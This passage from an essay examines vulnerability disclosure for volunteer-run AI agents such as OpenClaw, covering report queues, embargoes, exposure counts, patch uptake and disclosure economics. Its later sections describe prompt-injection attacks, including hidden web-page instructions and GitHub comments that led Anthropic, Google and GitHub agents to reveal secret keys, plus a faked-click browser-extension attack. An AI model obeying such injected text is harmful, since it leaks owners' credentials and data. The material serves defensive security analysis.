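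OpenClaw's real capacity was probably well above five a day, since an advisory usually appears only after someone has dealt with the report. But advisories leave out invalid reports. If only 75% of reports were valid, as at rclone, the team would have had to read nearly 17 a day.

Any sensible team will handle serious reports first. Suppose that a third of the reports are serious. They take up 4.2 of the team's five places a day, so they hardly wait at all. The other 8.3 reports a day share the remaining 0.8 places, and after twelve days 90 reports are waiting, all of them minor. If serious reports keep coming at the same rate, a new minor one will wait 108 days, longer than a 90-day disclosure window. Many minor flaws will therefore still be unfixed when their deadline passes, including some that attackers can combine into a serious attack.

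A careful fix takes time even when it gets top priority. On 15 September curl received a report of a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run commands on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, with fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities. Stenberg says the team didn't want to cause new problems by rushing. The wait was reasonable for a flaw that was very hard to exploit, but a month would be a long time to leave an OpenClaw gateway open.

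### Maintainers who refuse embargoes

Some maintainers have decided that they don't have time to keep security reports secret. The best-known is Nick Wellnhofer, who was the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, an XML-reading library that Apple, Google and Microsoft build into their products. He had been spending several hours a week on security reports. Brockmeier (2025) reports in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that in May 2025 Wellnhofer announced he would make these reports public on arrival and fix the bugs like any others, when he had time.

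A researcher at a security company had opened three security reports the day before. In one, the researcher asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date but offered no patch. The project had received about $11,000 in donations, $10,000 of it from Google.

Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to the related GNOME project, worried that attackers would use flaws published in this way. Catanzaro thought it better to let the disclosure deadlines pass if Wellnhofer was burning out and the companies wouldn't help. Either way, the flaw becomes public without a fix, but publishing at once gives both attackers and people who could write a fix more time. The tradeoff is worthwhile if people are willing to help, but Wellnhofer said there were no candidates to take over even part of the work.

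curl's policy since 26 October is more selective, since only its less serious flaws are public from the start. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use them. In return, he hopes that outsiders will help judge the reports, check the fixes and spot similar mistakes before the release, since people with AI tools were already doing this right after each one. He doesn't expect less work per report, only more people to share it. Over 90% of curl's submissions in recent years turned out to be below high severity, so the private queue should become very short.

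A popular AI agent has many contributors, which makes it more like curl than libxml2. But its maintainers could put fewer flaws in the public queue, because a bug in an agent's gateway can expose the owner's mail and files, while a similar bug in curl might only crash a download.

A project that refuses embargoes can at least make clear what everyone should expect. Mike Hoye, another participant in the libxml2 discussion, proposed that projects publish maintenance terms on the principle that "access to code is no promise of access to people". A finder who reads such terms first can go straight to a coordinator or offer to write the patch. OSnews quotes a blunter warning from libxml2's own front page, that it is "foolish to use this software to process untrusted data". A later version, reproduced in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, repeats the warning more politely and adds that volunteers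 will work on the issues they want to. An agent's maintainer can't sensibly give that advice, because reading strangers' emails and web pages is much of what people install an agent for.

### How many OpenClaw gateways were open to the internet?

Once a fix is out, how soon it gets installed depends on the owners. Outsiders can count only the OpenClaw installations that are reachable from the internet, and published totals range from about 21,000 to more than 135,000.

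Much of the range in these counts comes from the method. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) searched for control pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already had the new name. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives the number that the security company Bitsight saw over 13 days. Several totals come from one team at another company, SecurityScorecard, and were reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* and the news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. longform.social gives a later figure from Censys.

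| Date (2026) | Who counted | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 instances | Control pages with one of the old names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | More than 30,000 instances | Everything seen during the period |
| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 instances | On 28,663 internet addresses |
| Undated | SecurityScorecard, in HEAL Security | 42,900 addresses | Addresses with a control page |
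| Undated | SecurityScorecard, in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | Over 135,000 instances | A total that was still rising |
| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 | Responses that match the program's behaviour |

The easiest mistake to make is confusing instances with addresses. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were at 28,663 addresses, about 1.4 instances per address. Its later figure of 42,900 is a number of addresses, so the increase was 50%. Comparing 42,900 with the 40,214 instances would wrongly give an increase of 7%.

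Counting over a longer period also raises the total. A 13-day total includes a gateway that was online for only one evening, and it may count a machine twice if its address changed. The same problem could explain part of SecurityScorecard's 135,000, if the company added new instances without removing those that had gone offline.

Censys' two figures suggest that exposure nearly tripled in two months, but some of the growth may come from better detection, because the second search didn't depend on the old names. longform.social reports that the search engine Shodan finds only a fraction as many, because its search relies on the program identifying itself by name. Any of these totals may also include decoys such as Fogel and Cohen's, since to a scanner a good decoy looks like a real gateway.

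An exposed gateway isn't necessarily vulnerable, since it may be up to date and have a strong password. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 instances open to remote code execution and 63% of deployments exploitable. The 12,812 are 32% of the 40,214 instances, so the 63% must either include less serious flaws or use a smaller total. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. This is weak evidence of attacks on OpenClaw, because hosting companies reassign addresses and the breach may have happened to a previous customer.

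SiliconANGLE also reports that a large share of the exposed instances were running outdated versions on 9 February, ten days after the January release. Knowing how that share changed over time would be useful, but it would be misleading on its own because new installations also lower the share. If 20,000 people have an old version and never update, and another 20,000 then install the new one, the outdated share falls from 100% to 50% although nobody has updated. To measure updating, a scanner has to follow the same machines from week to week.

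None of these scans cover agents on laptops that accept no outside connections. The malicious-link flaw could affect those agents too, and nobody knows how many were still running a vulnerable version.

### How quickly do owners update?

The best available comparison comes from other software. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues that covered 8.4 million vulnerable machines. It took 27 days for half of the machines to get the patch when programs updated themselves silently, and 41 days when owners had to update manually.

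If we assume that a constant share of the remaining machines gets the patch each day, the part still vulnerable after t days is 0.5^(t/27) with silent updates and 0.5^(t/41) with manual ones:

| Time since the patch | Still vulnerable, silent updates | Still vulnerable, manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 84% | 89% |
| 30 days | 46% | 60% |
| 90 days | 10% | 22% |

Some real owners update on the first day and others never do, so the table probably overstates the number of vulnerable machines in the first week and understates it after three months. Even so, silent updates make little difference in the first week, when a serious flaw is most likely to attract attackers. After the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow following a patch, more than half of the manually updated machines would still have been vulnerable.

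OpenClaw, a small project, released a stable fix for its January flaw three and a half days after the first report. If owners then updated at the manual pace, the typical owner waited another 41 days, so about 92% of the time between report and protection came after the fix. For a vendor that takes 110 days to write a patch, the same wait would be only 27% of the total. Keeping the flaw secret for longer before the release would have done little for OpenClaw's owners, but getting them to update sooner could have helped a great deal.

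Companies with security staff are slow too. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Organisations delay partly because an update can break things. Lbath and colleagues also cite research on automatic security updates to the components that programs are built from. Projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% stopped the program from building. For a hobbyist, fixing a vulnerability that exposes every connected account seems worth a 3% chance of breaking the agent, as long as it is easy to go back to the previous version.

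People who haven't updated might do so if somebody told them, but a scan finds a server's internet address, not the person running it. Hosting companies could help because they know who rents each server. BeyondMachines reports that 45% of exposed instances were on Alibaba Cloud, with many more on Tencent Cloud and DigitalOcean, so these three companies could have reached the owners of at least close to half of the exposed gateways, and probably most.

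The concentration might also help explain why sources disagree about how the gateways became exposed. BeyondMachines and SiliconANGLE say OpenClaw accepts connections from anywhere by default, while Censys says it accepts only local ones unless the owner changes this. A hosting company's ready-made installation could have a different default from the original. If so, that company could close thousands of gateways by changing the default for new customers and writing to existing ones.

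Nobody appears to have tested such warnings on OpenClaw's owners. A fair test would take a list of outdated gateways, warn the owners of a randomly chosen half, and scan both halves again two weeks later. Some owners would update without a warning, so looking only at the warned half would make the warnings seem more effective than they were. Leaving half of the owners uninformed is an ethical concern, but the test would only require sending their letters a short time later.

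### Copies that the fix doesn't reach

A fix for one agent may not protect people who run a variant of it. Pirch and colleagues describe a family of agents in the style of OpenClaw. Some, such as NVIDIA's NemoClaw, run an existing agent inside a protected environment, so their users need the repaired version of that agent. Others, such as the security-focused IronClaw and the deliberately small Nanobot, have different code. OpenClaw's patch may not apply to them, but they can have similar weaknesses, so their maintainers have to check their own code.

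Forks, the altered copies that people develop separately, fall in between. Their maintainers can usually reuse the original patch, but only after they notice it and adapt it to their own changes. A commenter on Brockmeier's article, comex, tried to work out which fixes Apple's published copy of libxml2 contained. The copy was based on a three-year-old version, and the list of differences was 448 kilobytes long, with newer security fixes mixed with Apple's own changes and hardly any explanations. If an expert needs that much effort to tell whether Apple's copy is safe, the user of a hobbyist's fork has little chance of telling whether theirs is.

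The same thing happens when other programs include a copy. A large US power company's scanner once found a file containing curl's code on a Windows machine, and the company asked Stenberg to update it. He couldn't, because another program had installed the file, and only the people who built that copy could safely replace it. Users of an app that bundles an AI agent likewise depend on whoever built that copy to replace it safely.

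OpenClaw's name changes added another obstacle to getting fixes installed. BeyondMachines reports that many exposed systems were still running outdated versions under the old names. An automatic updater normally checks for new versions of the installed package. If a project publishes fixes only under a new package name, the updater finds no update and the owner believes the program is up to date. A vulnerability scanner can also miss the outdated program, because it matches advisories to packages by name. A project that has to rename itself can avoid this by publishing a final release under the old name that moves users to the new package.

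Some agents run on servers that their owners have forgotten. A person who rents a server for a weekend experiment may lose interest within days and keep paying a few dollars a month without noticing. The agent keeps running with its owner's keys and accounts still connected. An update notice in the control page won't reach an owner who never opens it. Unless the agent can update itself, it stays vulnerable until the owner remembers it, the hosting company shuts it down or the credit card expires.

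## When does publishing a flaw do more good than harm?

A public advisory lets owners who read it the same day install the fix, or switch the agent off until there is one, but it only exposes owners who have forgotten about their agent to more attackers. Security researchers have argued since the mid-1990s about whether publication helps attentive owners more than it hurts the rest. Most of them had companies like Microsoft in mind, so some of their arguments don't apply to a project with no revenue and no customers to lose.

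### The argument over full disclosure

Schneier (2001), writing in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, says secrecy was normal in the early years of computer networks. People reported flaws to the vendor or, after 1988, to CERT, which published nothing until there was a fix. Vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years. The full-disclosure movement grew out of frustration with these delays. Its best-known outlet was Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers posted the flaws they found, sometimes with working exploits.

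In June 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy published a compromise, the *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*. An archive at the University of Fribourg describes it as the first attempt to formalise how finders deal with vendors. Under the policy, the finder emails the maintainer and waits five working days for a reply. If none comes, the finder should publish. A maintainer who replies can get more time, with no fixed limit, by reporting progress at least every five working days.

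The policy suits volunteers in that it requires an answer within a week but not a patch. The progress updates would be harder for them to manage. A team with 90 open reports would have to send 18 updates every working day, and if a project took a month off, as curl did in July, a flaw could be published before the end of the second week.

The debate became heated in 2001, after several worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had spread across the internet. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He wrote that all five of the worms he named used flaws with published instructions, that they used the published techniques, and that some copied the code and file names. Vendors had released patches as much as a year earlier,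 but few people had installed them.

In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), Elias Levy, Bugtraq's long-time moderator, examined Code Red, one of Culp's five worms. Its author had adapted it from an earlier worm that attacked a flaw whose details nobody had published. Code Red also used a more sophisticated method than the one in the public advisory, which conflicts with Culp's claim that the worms used the published techniques. Levy concluded that the announcement had triggered the worm but the details hadn't helped its author, and that Microsoft's own advisory could have triggered it just as easily. If Levy is right about Code Red, an announcement can trigger a worm even when it leaves out the details.

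Levy acknowledged in a message to Bugtraq five days earlier that detailed disclosure benefits people who care about security but, in the short term, hurts those who don't keep up. He doubted that the first group would give up its advantage to protect the second.

### The case for publishing, applied to a volunteer

Schneier's *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007) gives the fullest economic argument for publishing flaws. It argues that software companies treat flaws as a public relations problem because flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the company. Publication makes that problem bad enough that fixing the flaw is cheaper than ignoring it. Schneier accepts private reporting with a deadline, but thinks it works only as long as vendors know that the finder could publish everything.

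This assumes that a maintainer would otherwise ignore the flaw, which doesn't fit what happened in early 2026. OpenClaw's maintainers had fixed the token leak in the code before anyone published it, and Moltbook's founder closed his database within three hours of hearing from Wiz. O'Reilly had trouble getting an answer from Moltbook, but publishing a flaw does a lot of harm if the only aim is to get a reply.

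Bad publicity also has to hurt the developer. In an October 2000 interview quoted by the University of Fribourg, Levy said vendors would take security seriously only when their customers did. A volunteer may care a great deal about users and reputation, but publicity can't make a volunteer hire staff, and it may even backfire. Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2 unpaid, responded to the demands of people who reported security flaws by refusing to keep their reports secret.

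Publicity can still bring help from other people. Some of OpenClaw's many contributors could have written a patch for a flaw they knew about, and hosting companies could have warned their customers. The case for publication is much stronger for an abandoned agent, or a fork whose author has lost interest, because no one is working on a fix and waiting for one could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Levy asked on Bugtraq what opponents of disclosure would do about such software, and Culp's essay does not answer that question.

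The case for publishing also assumes that attackers find flaws without help. That assumption looks safer now than it did in 2001, because people with AI tools often find the same flaws. A researcher known as Weld Pond answered critics of disclosure by arguing that silence would reduce vandalism by amateurs but favour attackers who can find or buy flaws themselves. Those attackers could then use a flaw for months without anyone looking for it.

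The last premise is that users can act on the details. The Register (2001) argued that administrators of medium and large networks need exploit code to test their machines, but conceded that full disclosure may not directly benefit administrators of small ones. Someone running one agent on one laptop only needs to know which version is safe. People who protect many owners at once, such as hosting companies, developers of vulnerability scanners and maintainers of forks, need more detail. Levy observed that few scanners could detect the flaw behind Code Red's predecessor because so little about it was public.

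### The case against, applied to the same volunteer

Culp's first premise is that a published exploit lets a novice do what only an expert could do before. In 2001, a published exploit could save an attacker weeks of skilled work. Anand has since used a language model to produce an exploit from a patch in 30 minutes, so withholding exploit code probably delays attackers much less now, although it still hinders those who have no capable model or can't get one to write an exploit.

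Culp also argued that owners don't need to know how a flaw works to protect themselves, any more than they need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. For hobbyists, this is true once a fix exists. Before then, protective advice can reveal the flaw. For example, advising OpenClaw's owners in January not to put the gateway behind a proxy on the same machine would have shown attackers where to look.

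The premise that most people don't install patches is as true of hobbyists as it was of Culp's readers. It supports caution about publishing, but it also limits what a delay can achieve, because another month of secrecy wouldn't have protected owners who hadn't installed a patch after a year.

Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, argued in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game* (2007) that ten years of publishing flaws had left the rate of new ones about the same, and that researchers published mainly for free marketing. The reports on OpenClaw give the marketing claim some support, since many came from companies that sell security products. But a steady rate of new flaws doesn't show that publication failed to get the old ones fixed. A flaw is also no less real because its finder wants attention, though that motive is a reason to be suspicious about the timing. A company that wants headlines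 does best by publishing while the product is in the news, which for OpenClaw was when its maintainers were busiest.

### Is it worth finding the flaw at all?

Eric Rescorla tested the assumption that both sides shared. Finding flaws is useful if it removes them before attackers get to them, but each announcement also causes attacks on people who haven't updated. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), supposes that a researcher is the first to discover a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet forever. Reporting leads to a fix and an announcement, and then to public attacks that cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the public ones. If p is the chance of rediscovery, reporting is better only when

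p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, publishing a flaw does more good than harm only when the probability p that someone else would find it is above 80%. Rescorla deliberately favoured disclosure by assuming that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

To estimate p, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, Rescorla examined whether discoveries use up the supply of flaws. If a program has few flaws, two people will often find the same one, and new discoveries should become rarer as the program ages. If the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero. His cleaned version of a US government database contained 1,391 flaws with known dates. He also followed four products separately, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Red Hat Linux 7.0, with 51. None of the four showed a statistically clear decline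 in discoveries. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group did.

The decline was slow even in the full data set, which exaggerates it. On that curve, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within t months is 1 − e^(−t/48.6), or about 6% in 90 days and 22% in a year. Rescorla then assumed that all flaws would eventually come out and discounted future harm by 3 to 12% a year. Under these assumptions, reporting a flaw was worthwhile only if it would do at least 12% more damage when attackers found it first than when it was reported, or 52% more at the higher discount rate, and he thought both unlikely.

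The result was controversial. In an exchange with Rescorla on a cryptography mailing list, Birger Toedtmann objected that the model left out automated, large-scale attacks. A lone attacker who knows of a secret flaw can write a program that hits everyone, and then C_priv isn't small. Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD and found evidence that the rate of discovery was falling, and strong anecdotal evidence that researchers working independently find the same flaws.

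The inputs for a new AI agent are very different from Rescorla's. Given the duplicate discoveries at OpenClaw and Moltbook, p may be close to 1 for the easy flaws. At p = 1, the inequality holds whenever secret attacks do any damage. The discount also works in the other direction. Rescorla assumed a constant number of vulnerable machines, and noted that this is wrong for software that is gaining users. If an agent's user base doubles in a month, a month of silence doubles the number of people a later attack could reach.

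*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a compatible conclusion by modeling a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also discloses the flaw. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if finding unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. AI tools have made finding them easier, and it was already fairly easy in software written in a few weekends.

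### What a deadline does to the person writing the fix

Someone who reports a flaw has to choose how long to wait before publishing it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body like CERT/CC that sets a protected period, during which the flaw stays secret, and a vendor that then decides when to release its patch. In their model, the vendor usually releases the patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to make the vendor act sooner. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

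In a simple model, a vendor that bears only part of its users' losses takes too long to patch. Suppose finishing a patch in T days costs K/T, because faster work costs more, and users lose h for each day without it. The total cost, K/T + hT, is lowest at T = √(K/h). A vendor that bears only a share s of its users' losses will choose T = √(K/(sh)). If the total cost is lowest at 30 days, a vendor that bears a ninth of the losses will take √9 = 3 times as long, or 90 days. A deadline corrects this by adding a penalty for being late.

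When a volunteer is slow to fix a flaw, the likely reason is other demands on their time, such as a full-time job and dozens of other reports. A disclosure deadline doesn't reduce those demands. If it expires before a fix is ready, the flaw becomes public and the volunteer has to fix it in a hurry. A deadline also has no effect on maintainers who are already fast. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, released a stable fix after three and a half days, before either a 30-day or a 90-day deadline would have expired.

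Sending a patch with the report does lower K. If the patch halves the work, the best T falls by 29% for companies and volunteers alike, without any threats. Deadlines are still useful when a company earns money from an agent or when a maintainer has stopped answering, but in the second case they serve to warn the owners.

### A simple model of exposure

In a 2001 essay, Schneier describes the danger from a flaw as a curve that rises as more people learn of the flaw and falls as owners install the fix. He calls the area under the curve the window of exposure, and argues that both sides of the disclosure debate want to shrink it but disagree about how. With a few assumptions, we can estimate when delaying publication helps.

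Suppose mass attacks begin two days after someone publishes the details, and owners update at the steady rates assumed in the previous section, with half-lives of 27 days for silent updates and 41 for manual ones. If the details come out on the day of the update's release, attacks begin on day 2, when 95% of owners are still exposed with silent updates and 97% with manual ones. If the finder waits four weeks to publish them, attacks begin on day 30, when 46% are still exposed with silent updates and 60% with manual ones.

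This benefit is large and was the reason for Project Zero's old 30-day extension. But it depends on attackers needing the finder's write-up. If they can work out the flaw from the patch, attacks start on day 2 whatever the finder does, and withholding the write-up only leaves owners less aware of the danger.

Now suppose that other attackers already know the flaw, and that each day they reach a fraction a of the owners who are still exposed. Let u be the fraction who install the fix each day, which is ln 2/27 = 2.6% for silent updates and ln 2/41 = 1.7% for manual ones. If the details stay secret, each owner is in a race between the fix and the attackers, and the attackers win with probability a/(a + u). If the details come out, mass attacks reach a share q of the exposed owners before they protect themselves. Waiting pays as long as a/(a + u) is less than q, or in other words as long as

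a < u × q/(1 − q).

| Exposed owners hit after publication (q) | Waiting stops paying when secret attackers reach, per day: silent updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% of exposed owners | 15% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The answer depends heavily on q, which depends on how owners respond to publication. If publication changes nobody's behaviour, q is close to 100% and holding the details back is better against all but the fastest secret attackers. If it gets three quarters of the exposed owners to act in time, waiting is worse even when secret attackers reach only 1% a day. For hobbyists who never see an advisory, q is probably high. Faster updates also strengthen the case for a short delay. If an agent updated half of its remaining exposed copies every day, fewer than 1% would still be exposed after a week, and a finder would lose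 little by holding back the details until then.

Publishing before a fix exists is a different decision, because owners can only use a workaround. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that publishing now would save 20% of owners from attack, while publishing later with a fix would save 50% of those whom secret attackers haven't already reached. If secret attackers reach owners at a daily rate a, a share e^(−aT) is still unreached after T days. Waiting is better if 0.5 × e^(−aT) is more than 0.2, which means that aT must be below about 0.92. If a fix takes 90 days, publishing now is better once secret attackers reach more than about 1% of owners a day. If it takes three and a half days, as at OpenClaw, they would have to reach about 26% a day.

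That calculation assumes that secret attackers exist. If the probability that they do is only p, then waiting would save 0.5 × (1 − p) of the owners on average, even if any attackers reached everyone during the wait. This is less than 20% only if p is above 60%. A vague worry that someone else may know is therefore a poor reason to publish before there is a fix, at least when the workaround is much worse than the fix. In September, however, Amazon had records of an attack on MONAI Label, so p was 100%. The patch came 69 days later. With the same invented percentages, an early warning would have been better if the attackers were reaching more than 1.3% of exposed servers a day.

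The quality of the workaround matters just as much. If it would protect 45% of owners instead of 20%, publishing can be better once p exceeds 10%. Giving owners the workaround without giving attackers the method would be better still.

### Announcing a flaw without the method

Partial disclosure means announcing that a flaw exists, or how to guard against it, while withholding how to exploit it. In 2001, Culp recommended a version of this in which the advisory would be published only after the patch was ready. It would name the affected products, describe the damage an attacker could do and list the steps users should take.

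The most prominent recent example is a joint statement of 5 December 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The statement recommends moving to the newer post-quantum standards, and the companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. It doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

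There are good reasons for partial disclosure in this case. Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics, and replacing the algorithms takes many months, so a normal embargo would either end far too early or leave everyone outside it with no reason to start. Replacements were already available, and organisations can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. But partial disclosure leaves people to guess the rest. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies' statement.

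Rain Forest Puppy rejected this approach in 2000. In his policy, he called warnings without full details "futile" because other researchers are then likely to discover the flaw and may not follow any rules about publishing it. He concluded that anyone who discloses part of a flaw should disclose all of it. Madhavapeddy's test with a vague description of the cohttp flaw gives some support to his concern about rediscovery, though it lacked a control. The cryptography statement also narrows the search by excluding the post-quantum standards, and rival laboratories can learn from it that the search can succeed.

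That encouragement can matter a great deal. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and a flaw is worth $100,000 to an attacker. If the attacker thinks there is a 2% chance of success, the expected return is $2,000 and the search isn't worth doing. If an announcement raises the chance to 50%, the expected return is $50,000. With a young AI agent, attackers hardly need the encouragement. After 470 advisories in 75 days, nobody would have doubted that OpenClaw had more flaws. Attackers learn very little from the news that there is another one, but a hint about which part of the program to examine could save them most of the work.

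Schneier objected instead that vendors used to dismiss warnings without details as "theoretical" and do nothing. This is a problem when an outsider issues the warning and the vendor denies it, but it mostly disappears if a maintainer who is already working on the fix issues the warning.

The maintainer of a personal agent can often advise users to switch it off until the new version comes out, which reveals almost nothing about the flaw. A hospital can't switch off its records system, but most people can manage for three days without a program that sorts their email. Maintainers would have to save such warnings for the worst flaws. OpenClaw's gateway alone had seven critical flaws in those 75 days, or about one every eleven days, and people who have to switch off their agent that often may start ignoring the warnings or stop using the agent.

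## What if the flaw lies in the model, an add-on or the design?

Advising people to switch off an agent until the new version comes out assumes that the new version will solve the problem. A disclosure window similarly assumes that there is a fault somebody can fix and an owner who will use the time to fix it. This was true of most of OpenClaw's coding flaws, but it is doubtful for prompt injection, add-ons written by criminals, and behaviour that the owner considers correct.

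### Why no patch removes prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's request and the email or web page it is working on as one stretch of text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with hidden instructions for an agent to disclose information from its conversation instead of summarising the page.

A programmer can fix a missing password check by adding one. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in the material it reads, because it needs that material to do its task. Developers can train the model to resist such instructions or filter out suspicious text, but these defences only lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a new defence cuts that chance from 50% to 5% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, someone who sends an agent 20 emails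 still has about a 64% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95^20). The same email may fail every time, but an attacker can easily reword it.

Maintainers have more control over what happens after an injection succeeds, because a hijacked agent can use only the tools and keys it has. An agent that sorts bug reports, for example, doesn't need permission to change the code. A report about prompt injection therefore often describes two problems. No fix completely stops injected text from misleading the model, but maintainers can usually remove the unnecessary access that made the injection dangerous.

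Some attacks on agents don't depend on fooling the model. The company Manifold Security found that any browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email by faking a click (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real. Its developers can add that check, so an ordinary disclosure window suits this case, even though Constantin presents it and three other attacks as examples of the same flaw.

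### One attack, three companies

Aonan Guan tested prompt injection on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that work inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automatic jobs on a software project. The agents had access to the project's secret keys and read comments and proposed changes from strangers. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) reports that text in those comments and proposals could make all three agents reveal the keys. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the attack from Anthropic's agent to the other two.

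All three companies confirmed the findings and paid him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but their responses were quite different:

| Company | Reward | Response | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the problem critical, but said the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
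| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Gave the model extra safety instructions |
| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known issue, and later an "architectural limitation" | Said it was looking for ways to restrict access further |

Guan told SecurityWeek that neither Anthropic's fix nor Google's had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic's agent could still use tools it didn't need for reviewing code, and Google's had the same tools as before. GitHub first closed the report, saying it couldn't reproduce the attack, but reopened it after Guan showed that GitHub's own software contained filters meant to prevent this kind of theft.

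According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and GitHub paid its bounty in March 2026. By the time Guan published in mid-April, six months after the report to Anthropic, none of the companies had issued an advisory or requested a CVE number. In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan said that some users were deliberately staying on a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger.

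The companies could argue that the danger depended on each project's settings. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of the code, so only some projects risked leaking secrets this way. Lyons also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which recommends that a maintainer approve outside contributions before the agent looks at them. That is good advice, but people mostly read documentation while setting up a tool, and maintainers who had done so the previous year had little reason to read it again.

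An advisory could have given those projects the same advice in November without including working attack text. People already knew that agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, so attackers would have learned little from the warning. There was a better case for keeping the exact text private while the companies improved their defences. The Next Web describes such vulnerabilities as "already being exploited in the wild", but the thefts it reports on these three agents were Guan's own demonstrations.

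### Should the maintainer or the model company hear first?

The attack worked on all three agents because each read text from strangers and had access to powerful tools and valuable keys. A personal agent usually does too, and it may also work with models from many companies. Wang and colleagues list models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qianwen among those OpenClaw can use.

A finder can get some idea of who can help by changing one part at a time and rerunning the attack. If the attack works on one agent whichever model it uses, the agent's maintainer can probably do the most, by removing access or making the agent ask its owner for confirmation. If it works on many agents but only with one model, that model's developer should hear about it too. The finder should repeat each test, since models don't always respond the same way. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has about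 a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

When it's unclear where the flaw lies, it makes sense to tell both the maintainer and the model's developer, starting with the maintainer. A maintainer may be able to restrict a tool the same day, while training a model to resist an attack takes longer and might not work on the next version of the attack.

A company may not accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Another 8% gave only a contact address, 16% had a policy but offered no rewards, and 40% paid for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

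Among policies that mention a particular kind of AI flaw, acceptance depends heavily on how the vendor describes it:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

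Piao and colleagues report a 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection, but this is ten out of only 14 mentions, and less than 4% of the 264 vendors. Most of the other vendors don't mention it, but they may still accept reports of it. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws, but it still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

Among vendors that exclude AI flaws, seven said that the behaviour was expected, eight wanted more evidence of harm, and five excluded results that researchers couldn't reproduce reliably. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's safety "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Bug bounties pay for individual flaws, so this is a fair reason not to pay for every sentence that fools a model, but researchers still need somewhere to report these problems. OpenAI offers a separate channel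 for them.

A finder can make a report more likely to be accepted by describing what the attack achieved. A company that doesn't accept jailbreak reports will probably still want to know that a stranger can read its customers' files. However, the study covers companies on lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner, and its data end in August 2025, before OpenClaw existed, so it offers little evidence of how volunteers handle such reports.

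### One report for several recipients

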